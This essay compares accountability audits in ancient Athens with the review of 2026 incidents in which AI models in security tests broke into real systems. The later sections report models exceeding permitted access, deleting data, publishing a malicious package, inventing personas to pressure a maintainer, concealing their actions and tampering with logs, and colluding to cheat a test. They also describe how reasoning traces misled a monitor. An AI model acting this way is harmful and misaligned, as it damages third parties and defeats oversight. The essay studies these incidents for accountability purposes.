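Aeschines' most striking witnesses were Phocians. Demosthenes had told the judges to disregard the absence of Phocian accusers, since the exiles were too frightened or too poor to come. Aeschines produced Phocians who spoke for him, along with exiles from Boeotia. He said that after the surrender one delegation had wanted to throw the grown men of Phocis off a cliff, and that he had obtained a hearing for the Phocians and saved their lives. People whose country he had supposedly sold had little reason to make this up, although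 they could have been grateful for his help after the surrender and still been angry about, or unaware of, what he had done before it.

Aeschines also attacked the record of his accuser, Demosthenes. Demosthenes had defended Philocrates in court, joined the embassy on Philocrates' nomination and arranged front seats in the theatre for Philip's envoys. When Cersobleptes' representative asked to join the peace, Demosthenes was presiding over the Assembly and tried to refuse a vote on the request, yet at the trial he wept over Cersobleptes' fate. Aeschines called as witnesses the men who had presided with Demosthenes.

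Aeschines and Demosthenes contradicted each other about when Demosthenes had proposed a vote of thanks. Aeschines said it was after the second embassy, which Demosthenes now called a betrayal. Demosthenes said he had proposed one only after the first, when nobody yet suspected anything, and he challenged Aeschines to produce a later one. Demosthenes is more believable on this question because he had the Council's resolution read out, while Aeschines cites no document at this point in his speech.

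As a member of the embassy, Demosthenes knew things that no outsider could, but he also needed somebody else to take the blame. He admitted this to the judges, saying he feared that the Athenians might one day destroy him along with the others and that he wanted a verdict recording how differently he had behaved. In his favour, he had complained to the Council as soon as he returned, before Phocis fell, and had refused to serve on the next embassy. The early complaint matters because an accuser who speaks up before a disaster deserves more trust than one who waits to see how things turn out.

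But Demosthenes damaged himself with a story that Aeschines had drunkenly abused a captive woman from Olynthus. According to Aeschines, the judges shouted Demosthenes down. Aeschines, whom Demosthenes was prosecuting for bribery, then called an Olynthian exile to testify that Demosthenes had offered him a bribe of 1,000 drachmas to support the story.

Aeschines ended by asking why he alone, out of ten ambassadors, had to answer for the peace, when he had "nothing but words under his control". Demosthenes had already answered this by arguing that ambassadors command no ships or fortresses, so an audit of an embassy can examine only their words and their use of time.

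### Canvassing, powerful friends and the verdict

Demosthenes opened his speech by complaining that people had pestered the judges while the lots were being drawn. Athenian rules made such pressure less effective but did not stop people from trying it. The Athenians chose judges by lot on the day, so a litigant's friends had little time to find out whom to approach. Judges also voted in secret, and Demosthenes reminded them that nobody who begged for a favour would learn who had granted it.

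The support of well-known men was harder to guard against, because it was legal and took place in open court. Aeschines called on Eubulus, a leading politician who had backed the peace, and on Phocion, a respected general. Demosthenes tried to discredit Eubulus in advance by saying that he had refused to plead for his own cousin and had once prosecuted a man for paying seven minas to a sacred fund three days late, yet was now rescuing someone accused of selling out the city's allies. Eubulus might have thought Aeschines innocent, but he also had his own reasons to defend the peace, and the judges could not tell whether he spoke from conviction or self-interest.

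The judges acquitted Aeschines. *The Public Orations of Demosthenes, volume 2* (2003) places the verdict some time before Philip invaded Epirus late in 343. A later source gives the margin as thirty votes. If that is right, about fifteen judges changing sides would have convicted him. In his introduction to *On the Embassy*, the translator A. W. Pickard-Cambridge calls the result remarkable, because the Athenians were by then thoroughly exasperated with the peace and the men who had made it. He also notes that Athenian orators accused each other of corruption almost routinely, so the charge alone may not have impressed the judges much.

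The acquittal did not settle whether Aeschines had lied, taken money or merely believed what he wanted to believe. He kept all his rights as a citizen, and seven years later he used them to block Demosthenes' crown.

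## Bribed, mistaken and feared verdicts in Athenian audits

Oranges' list of audit trials from 478 to 330 BC has nineteen main entries, but two of them cover three generals each, so her summary table counts 23 trials. Thirteen ended in conviction and ten in acquittal, including Aeschines' trial. She marks three of the acquittals as uncertain.

| Defendants | Trials | Convictions | Acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|
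| Generals | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Other men | 7 | 2 | 5 (three uncertain) |
| Total | 23 | 13 | 10 |

Seven of the convicted men received fines. The known amounts range from 100 minae (10,000 drachmas) for the general Phormio to 100 talents (600,000 drachmas) for the general Timotheus. The Athenians later remitted both fines, and one on Aristides, who had overseen the public revenues. They sentenced three generals to death in their absence. Oranges gives no sentence for the other three convicted men, but their accusers asked, or may have asked, for the death penalty.

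### Why this is not a conviction rate

The final audit did not ordinarily carry the death penalty, but it could lead to a separate prosecution. If a complaint alleged something as serious as treason, the accuser could bring an impeachment, which put the defendant's life at risk. An ancient commentator on Aeschines mentions that accusers sometimes did this. Oranges classes 14 of the 16 generals' trials as impeachments, one of them tentatively. Hansen thinks at least one of these, the trial of Anytus, began in the Assembly rather than in an audit, so historians disagree about which trials belong on the list.

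The courts convicted in 57% of the listed trials, but an ordinary official was much less likely to be convicted, because most audits led to no trial and Oranges could list only the trials that ancient writers mention. A second table lists nine cases too poorly recorded to reconstruct. Two of them, the audits of Pericles in 445 and Nicomachus in 404, led to no trial. Two probably ended in convictions, and the outcome of the other five is unknown.

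The list does not show how often generals were convicted either. Athens had ten generals a year, so there were nearly 1,500 generalships over the period. The eleven known convictions are less than 1% of these generalships, but 69% of the generals' trials in the table. The true share of generalships that ended in conviction was surely higher than the first figure, since the records of many cases must be lost, and far lower than the second.

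Half of the generals' trials fall between 428 and 409, when Thucydides and Aristophanes were active and Athens was at war with Sparta. The evidence for the general Laches' acquittal comes largely from Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, in which a dog called Labes goes on trial. The legal historian Douglas MacDowell doubted that Laches was ever tried, but Aka (2024), in *Εὔθυναι et procès pour corruption et malversations*, sees no reason for doubt.

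### Anytus and the loss of Pylos

In 409 BC the Spartans besieged Pylos, a fort on the coast of the Peloponnese that Athens had held since 425. The Athenians sent Anytus with thirty ships to relieve it. According to the historian Diodorus, storms stopped him from rounding Cape Malea, and he sailed home. The garrison, weakened by wounds and hunger, gave up the fort. The Athenians were furious and tried Anytus for treason, but the court acquitted him.

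Aristotle writes that Anytus escaped conviction by bribing the judges and was the first man to do so. He tells the story just after repeating a complaint that Pericles had lowered the quality of judges by introducing pay for them. Pericles had introduced the pay decades before the trial, so it is a poor explanation for the bribe.

The historian Dominique Lenfant rejects the story. The trial of a general for treason needed at least 500 judges, so she thinks Anytus would have had to bribe several hundred. She suggests the judges may have taken the bad weather into account. In her account, Anytus's enemies then spread a rumour of bribery, a comic poet exaggerated it, and later writers took it as fact. Aka accepts the story, partly because he considers Aristotle generally reliable on Athenian institutions. He suggests that Anytus bribed a few judges who won over the rest, or that he belonged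 to a group powerful enough to influence them.

Lenfant's figure is too high, because Anytus needed only enough votes to change the result, and a tie counted as an acquittal. If 300 of 500 judges meant to convict, he had to win over 50, which is still a lot of people to keep quiet. There was also an innocent explanation, a storm, which the judges could easily check because thirty warships would have carried about 6,000 men who all knew whether it had happened.

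Oranges points out that Diodorus and Plutarch both report the bribe with some reserve, and she thinks the judges probably acquitted Anytus because his excuse turned out to be true. Anytus also made enemies among later writers by helping to prosecute the philosopher Socrates, whose followers had good reason to repeat stories against Anytus. He may have bribed some judges, but the evidence is poor.

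### Choosing the judges on the morning of the trial

The same-day lottery that hampered canvassers also made judges much harder to bribe. Aristotle describes the procedure of his own time in detail:

1. Each man who wanted to serve went to his tribe's entrance with a boxwood ticket. It carried his name and one of ten letters, and he dropped it into the chest marked with that letter.
2. An archon drew one ticket from each chest. Its owner hung up the other tickets from that chest on a bar. The Athenians picked this man by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might have cheated.
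3. The archon then drew black and white dice. Each white die selected five tickets.
4. Each selected man drew a counter with the letter of a court on it. An attendant gave him a staff in that court's colour, so that he could not slip into a different one.
5. Two of the archons drew lots to decide which official would preside in which court.

Aristotle says the fourth step was meant to stop anyone from gathering the judges he wanted in a particular court. Presiding officials also received their courts by lot, so they could not know in advance which one they would have.

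If 2,000 men turn up and 500 of them will hear a case, each man has a one in four chance of sitting on it. A defendant who needs 50 bribed judges in that court must bribe about 200 men beforehand, and any of them could report him. He also cannot check that the 50 kept their word. Each judge received two ballots, one with a pierced stem and one with a solid stem, and covered the stems with his hand as he voted.

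No ancient source connects this system with Anytus, and Aristotle discusses the two in widely separated chapters. MacDowell thought that after Anytus's trial the Athenians introduced penalties for bribing judges. That is plausible, but it would have been a different reform. The lottery may have been a response to several scandals, or to none in particular.

It also protected only the last stage of an audit. The Athenians chose the auditors by lot too, but for a whole year, so an official had plenty of time to find out who they were and approach them. He could also try to bribe his accuser, as some candidates allegedly did at the scrutiny. If governments assign outside auditors to AI companies at random, they should make the draw shortly before each audit.

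### Blackmail at the audit

An accuser could also make money from officials who had done nothing wrong. In 419/8 BC the speechwriter Antiphon wrote a defence for a man charged over the death of a boy in a chorus he was responsible for. In a passage that Faraguna quotes in *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents*, the defendant alleges that one of his accusers, Philocrates (not the ambassador of 346), "shook down and blackmailed other officials when they presented their accounts".

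Philocrates had accused the king-archon of terrible offences in connection with the case but brought no charge at the king-archon's audit. The defendant took this silence as proof that the king-archon was innocent. The argument undermines itself, because if Philocrates was a blackmailer, he might also have kept quiet because someone had paid him. Still, it suggests that the judges would find blackmail at an audit believable.

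Severe penalties made this kind of blackmail more profitable. If an honest treasurer saw a one in twenty chance that a court would wrongly convict him of stealing one talent, or 6,000 drachmas, the tenfold penalty of 60,000 drachmas would give him an expected loss of 3,000. He would gain on average by paying a blackmailer any smaller sum to leave him alone. If a thief had to repay only what he took, the treasurer's expected loss would be 300 drachmas, and a blackmailer could extract far less from him. The city could keep the penalty and still reduce the danger by making wrongful convictions rarer.

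In Plutarch's story about Aristides, the audit penalised honesty more directly. As overseer of the public revenues in the 470s, Aristides showed that earlier officials, above all Themistocles, the leading politician of the day, had stolen a great deal. Themistocles gathered accusers and had Aristides convicted of theft at his audit. The best citizens protested, and the people cancelled his fine and appointed him to the same post again. This time he pretended to regret his strictness and let the thieves carry on. They praised him and campaigned for his reappointment, until he told the Athenians that he was more ashamed of this honour than of his earlier conviction.

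The story is too neat to trust in detail. Plutarch took at least part of it from Idomeneus, a much later writer, and some scholars think the office is an anachronism. Aka finds it odd that Aristides had authority to examine his colleagues' accounts, but still concludes that politicians used audits to settle scores. The story does show a real weakness in audits. Exposing theft makes an official enemies who will turn up at his audit, so it is safer for him to ignore the theft and make friends.

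### Nine treasurers and a tenth

The worst mistake on record concerns the treasurers who managed the money of Athens' alliance, probably in the 450s or 440s BC. Antiphon describes it in *On the Murder of Herodes*, a speech he wrote for a young man from Mytilene on trial for murder. The Athenians convicted all ten treasurers over missing money and executed nine. The tenth, Sosias, was already in the hands of the officials in charge of executions when the people learned how the money had really gone missing and released him. According to Antiphon, the nine who had been executed were innocent.

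Faraguna notes that no other source mentions this and that Antiphon's account is too vague, and surely too dramatic, for anyone to reconstruct the case. Antiphon does not explain what happened to the money. Todd thinks the story may be invented and that its wording may conceal something. If it is true, he says, someone other than Sosias may have stolen the money, or the treasurers may have lost track of it in muddled accounts.

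The defendant stood to gain from a story about judges who convicted too quickly. But he told it to a large Athenian court and said that the older judges would remember the affair, which would have been risky if nothing like it had happened. The historian S. V. Tracy has tried to connect the affair with a gap in the inscriptions that recorded the alliance's payments. One year's list is missing, and he suggests that the Athenians could not carve it because they had lost the money, the records or both. That would fit the story, although the list might be missing for other reasons.

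Faraguna thinks the charge arose at the treasurers' final audit. Because the penalty was death, he suspects that the accusers impeached the board for treason or a similar crime, not just mismanagement. The auditors may not have been experts either. In his *Politics*, Aristotle lists supervising officials among the duties that need great experience and trustworthiness. The Athenians of his day chose auditors by lot, which made favouritism harder but did not ensure experience.

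The death penalty made a mistake about money irreversible. When the people changed their minds about Aristides, Phormio and Timotheus, they could cancel the fines, though they may have done so because they wanted the men back in office. Sosias survived only because he was due to be executed last. If a court has to judge a whole board on unclear accounts, it should at least suspend the sentence while somebody looks for the money.

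### The generals of Arginusae

The Athenians punished another group together in 406 BC, after their fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands. The generals had failed to rescue the crews of wrecked Athenian ships, and they blamed a storm. Aristotle writes that the Athenians condemned all ten generals in a single decision, although some had taken no part in the battle and others had needed rescuing. The historian Xenophon, who gives a fuller account, writes that eight generals fought there and that the Athenians executed the six who returned.

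This was not an ordinary audit, because the Assembly removed the generals from office and later decided their fate itself. It held one vote for all of them, so no court heard each man's defence separately. But as in the treasurers' case, the Athenians punished a group for something that individual members may not have done. A general who was clinging to wreckage could hardly have organised a rescue. Xenophon adds that the Athenians soon regretted the executions and voted to prosecute the men who had misled them, but as with the treasurers, the correction came too late.

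Separate trials would have taken longer while Athens was still at war, but executing six experienced commanders also weakened the city's defences. The following year the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, and Athens had effectively lost the war. Nobody can know whether the executed commanders would have prevented this.

### Why Nicias would not sail home

Athenian generals had good reason to fear a trial even when they had made a sensible decision. In 424 BC the Greek cities of Sicily made peace with each other, and the three Athenian generals fighting there accepted the settlement and went home. Thucydides reports that the Athenians exiled Pythodorus and Sophocles and fined Eurymedon, on the charge that all three had taken bribes to leave when they could have conquered the island. He thought the Athenians had been so successful that they no longer distinguished the possible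 from the impossible.

Oranges's table lists Pythodorus and Sophocles as sentenced to death in their absence. Discussing Thucydides' own case, she argues that there is no evidence in the sources that a court could impose exile in an impeachment, so a man in exile had probably fled before the verdict. Thucydides, himself a general, had arrived too late to save the important city of Amphipolis from the Spartans in the winter of 424/3. She thinks he avoided his trial for fear of execution and that he answers the charges against him in his account of the campaign.

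In 413 BC the Athenians were back in Sicily, besieging Syracuse. After a heavy defeat, the general Demosthenes (not the later orator) wanted to leave, but his colleague Nicias refused. According to Thucydides, Nicias said that the men who would judge them at home had not seen the situation and would believe any clever speaker who attacked them. He also said that most of the soldiers now complaining of their danger would accuse their generals of taking bribes to withdraw once they were safely home. He would rather risk being killed by the enemy than be executed unjustly by the Athenians on a shameful charge.

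Nicias was describing what had happened to the three generals eleven years earlier. One of them, Eurymedon, was with him in Sicily. The Athenians had fined Eurymedon for leaving Sicily the last time, but he still agreed with Demosthenes that they should leave. The same threat therefore did not affect every general in the same way.

Nicias had other reasons to stay. He believed that the Syracusans were running out of money, and he was in touch with people in the city who wanted to surrender it. When he finally agreed to withdraw, the moon was eclipsed, and he insisted on waiting another 27 days, as the soothsayers advised. The Syracusans then destroyed the Athenian force and executed Nicias and Demosthenes. Fear of a trial delayed the retreat and so was one of several causes of the disaster.

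Thucydides is also not neutral on this subject, because he had a grievance against Athenian justice. He was in exile and not in Sicily, so he must have relied on others for the speech. Still, the fear he attributes to Nicias was reasonable, given what had happened in 424.

Other officials allegedly took drastic steps to avoid giving an account. In a speech in the collection of Demosthenes, the speaker claims that Timotheus took a command under the king of Persia to escape an audit at home. Diodorus claims that Pericles' young ward Alcibiades advised him to look for a way not to present his accounts, and that Pericles then started a war so that the Athenians would be too busy to examine his spending. Aka thinks the exchange with Alcibiades is probably exaggerated and finds the charge against Timotheus more believable, though it comes from a man who was suing Timotheus.

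### Did severity keep officials honest?

Some historians see the harsh trials more favourably. Jennifer Roberts, in a 1982 book on accountability in Athens, treated them as a normal part of democratic government rather than mainly as outbursts of popular anger. Officials knew they would have to answer for their conduct and that neither wealth nor fame would necessarily protect them. Callias and Timotheus, for example, were fined even though they were among the richest and best-known Athenians of their times.

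In *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, Pritchard (2014) argues that the city must have paid its poor officials. Many officials were poor men who lost earnings while they served, and he argues that they could not have made up the loss illegally because the Athenians punished bribery and embezzlement so severely. Hansen believes that the city stopped paying most officials in the fourth century, since the sources no longer mention such pay. If Hansen is right, poor officials had a stronger motive to steal, and the city relied more on the threat of punishment.

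Athens' laws against bribery were severe, but MacDowell concluded that they had failed to curb it. The writer Isocrates claimed that corruption among officials was worse in the fourth century than in the fifth, but Aka suspects him of exaggerating to win wider powers for the Areopagus.

The effect of a penalty depends on how well the court can tell the guilty from the innocent. Suppose the penalty is again 60,000 drachmas. If courts convict 90% of treasurers who steal and 5% of those who do not, honesty saves a treasurer 51,000 drachmas on average, and an honest treasurer's expected loss is only 3,000. If courts convict 80% of generals who retreat because of a bribe and 70% of those who retreat because they have to, refusing the bribe saves a general only 6,000 drachmas on average, while an honest retreat costs him 42,000, so the penalty gives him a much stronger reason to avoid retreating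 at all than to stay honest.

Doubling the penalty would double all of these amounts, so it cannot remove the problem. Inventories and dated accounts could improve a treasurer's chances of a fair verdict, although the story of Sosias, if true, shows that even financial records could mislead the Athenians. They had much less evidence when judging a retreat hundreds of miles away. Severe penalties therefore probably did more good in audits of money than in trials of generals. They did not leave Athens without commanders, since men kept standing for election, and Eurymedon served again after his fine.

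If a company dismisses the manager responsible whenever one of its AI agents fails, managers have a reason to do as Nicias did and keep a failing agent going in the hope that it recovers. The company would learn of problems sooner if it punished concealment severely and gave managers credit for promptly switching off a failing agent.

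## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the reviews that followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests, and by 9 September it had reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the first three. Anthropic added the fourth in a longer assessment that month, which also looked more closely at why the models had acted as they did.

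### What the models had been told

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information, the flag, on a made-up company's computers. An outside firm, Irregular, built all the exercises. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it was not given a list of the systems it was allowed to attack. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that block hacking in its public models, to measure what the models could do without them.

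In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious harm. The made-up company in the model's exercise had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In the worst run, it downloaded users' email addresses, retrieved chat histories and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's system exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

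The other two incidents began when a model lost its target. In one, the exercise automatically shut down the target machine while an unreleased research model was still working. The model looked for a replacement, broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising the company's name. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also entered a third party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.

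A model that can't solve a task or quit it has a strong reason to look elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

### How the incidents came to light

The table compares Anthropic's incidents with a separate one at AISI, the British government's testing institute.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
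|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | From April 2026 | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January 2026 | Staff gathering records for METR in August | 9 September |
| AISI's | 25–28 July 2026 | A security alert on 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic moved fast once it began its review on 23 July. It found the first three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Almost all the delay came before the review, when nobody was looking for incidents. The oldest of the first three was about three months old and the fourth about seven months old when Anthropic found them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

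Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the break-ins took so long to find. The company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. Across the four incidents, models broke into real systems in seven runs. If a reviewer checks one run in ten at random, the chance of missing all seven is 0.9^7, or 48%.

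Anthropic used AI agents for its first search, which covered 141,006 runs. The search missed a set of records in which models also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

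Finding the known incidents again is only weak evidence that the wider search worked. A search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time, and the designers of the actual search already knew what those four looked like. The first scan looked for internet access, so it could not rule out harm inside Anthropic's own systems.

The fourth incident turned up while staff were preparing records for an outside reviewer, which suggests that even the prospect of an outside review can improve a company's own search. Anthropic first had to work out which records to search, whereas Athenian auditors already knew which officials were due to give an account.

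### What the records showed about intent

These records contain every action the models took in runs of 10 to 34 hours and the reasoning they wrote as they went, which is far more than any Athenian auditor had. Anthropic still misread them at first. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

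Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet it could see was fake. To test this reasoning, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

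The researchers also edited the evidence and replayed the run from the point where the model settled on its plan. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

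These replays are better evidence of recklessness than the model's written reasoning, because they show that its stated doubts had little effect on what it did. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no sign that they had their own goals, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

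One result fits less well with that last finding. When researchers interrupted replays to ask Mythos 5 about harm, it acknowledged possible harm about 13% of the time, compared with 27% when they told it that its operators would not read the answer. This suggests that the model was less frank when it expected its operators to read the answer, though that is not the same as hiding an attack.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given permission, it said every time that its actions were not permitted. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. One clear sentence in the original instructions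 might therefore have prevented this incident.

The research model looked best in July because it was the only one of the first three to stop on its own, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

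An auditor who had only the record of that run would have judged the model too favorably. Replaying a decision requires the record and a working copy of the model, and usually only the developer has both. The judges at Aeschines' audit could not rerun his embassy to see whether he would make the same promises.

Even with replays, Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. The researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where the model had referred to a simulation, the tools' output indicated that the environment was real. But their output can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

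The model's written reasoning could also mislead the software checking it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself based on a Claude model, on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. But it caught the research model's attack only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. An auditor should therefore assess an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

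### The incident at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its own four incidents.

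AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but admitted that several cases had come close. Its general security monitoring raised an alert when data left one of its machines through an anonymity network, and AISI ended every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. Such monitoring might have caught the problem up to three days earlier.

Faulty instructions explain only part of the agent's behaviour. In some runs, they led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits, but in others it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still broke the rules.

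AISI (2026) and Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour separately and published their findings on 23 October. AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, and they recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that no real people are involved.

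Newer Claude models did better, but it is unclear why. In Anthropic's simulation of the break-ins, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. More simulations of the same kind may not settle this, because in Anthropic's the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

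### Harm done by a safety test

An Athenian candidate could not steal public money while the judges questioned him, but testing whether an AI agent can break into computers means giving it tools and letting it try. If the test environment fails to contain the agent, it can do real damage before anyone has decided whether to release it.

Such tests also encourage the conduct they are supposed to reveal, because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles and testers run them thousands of times. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to seal their environments by default, confirm that each challenge has a solution and use monitoring that can end a run. It also wants them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet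 access" would be false.

These are sensible changes, but a sealed environment is less realistic, and AISI had allowed internet access for the sake of realism. Developers worry that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5 shows the opposite danger, that a model may behave worse in the real world because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic suspects that its training contributes to this. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether a situation is real may lean towards thinking it is simulated.

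### The company as its own auditor

Anthropic designed the searches, ran them and judged how serious each incident was. It published the record of Mythos 5's run but said in July that it could not yet release the others without exposing the affected organisations. Outsiders could therefore check Anthropic's reading of the most worrying run but had to rely on its account of the other six. METR had agreed to investigate, with wide access to records and to staff who could share confidential information, but had not yet done so when Anthropic published its September assessment.

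OpenAI's disclosure came first, and outsiders also reported on it sooner. The company's findings and the outside investigation both appeared on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so auditors cannot assume that an agent's records are complete.

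OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July. An auditor limited to one week cannot find out whether the trouble started earlier. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better in this respect because it includes records from outside the periods of the incidents. Anthropic had more control over an earlier METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

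According to Out-Law, a legal news service, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. A stunt is hard to believe of AISI, which had no model to sell and was admitting that its own test had gone wrong. GitHub, which hosted the software project, also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Anthropic had a model to sell, but its September findings were more damaging than its July ones.

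The most damaging finding was about a choice Anthropic made before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks that it could not properly complete, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. A company that wanted only to protect itself would hardly have published this, and an outsider reading the models' records would never have found it, but readers still cannot tell what else the company found and left out.

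Athenian judges could fine an official or condemn him to death, whereas Anthropic's review was meant to find causes and fix them. Anthropic said it was following a blameless approach while treating the fixes as its own responsibility. A blameless approach makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it does not settle who should pay for the damage. An expert quoted by Scientific American argued that people must take responsibility for what agents do, since people create them and give them their tasks. At least two companies share responsibility for these incidents, because Irregular built the exercises and Anthropic ran its models in them without checking that the exercises were sealed.

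## Outside auditors for AI companies

After the break-ins of 2026, AI companies did most of the investigating themselves. On 29 September, less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised in the accord to bring in outside auditors. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

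### What the companies signed

The Accord is voluntary and two pages long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

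Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The company therefore chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The clause sets no terms for access, so each contract must settle whether the auditor can test the model without its safeguards and read its full records, or can see only a set of documents. The report goes to the board committee, and the four layers include no duty to publish it or send it to the government, and no penalty if the findings are bad.

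Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives three conditions for accountability. A body must be able to demand information about what an agent has done, discuss it with whoever is responsible, and impose a sanction. He argues that there is no accountability without the sanction. The board committee can hold the company's own safety staff accountable in all three ways, but under the Accord nobody outside the company can hold the company accountable in any of them.

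The arrangement is still better than an internal review alone, because directors who ignore an auditor's written warning about a fault are easier to blame and sue if it later causes serious damage. But Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, so the signatories have little reason to expect the government to intervene.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to the statement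 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

On this timetable, the companies can hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and the companies will apparently write those standards themselves. A company with an easy standard could then pass an honest audit, much as Nicomachus, if he did alter the laws, could have kept accurate accounts under rules he had written himself.

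The December statement also describes a different job for the auditor. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, which a firm could do largely by inspecting procedures and records. The White House now says the auditor will monitor model safety, which would mean testing the models, and few firms are good at both kinds of work.

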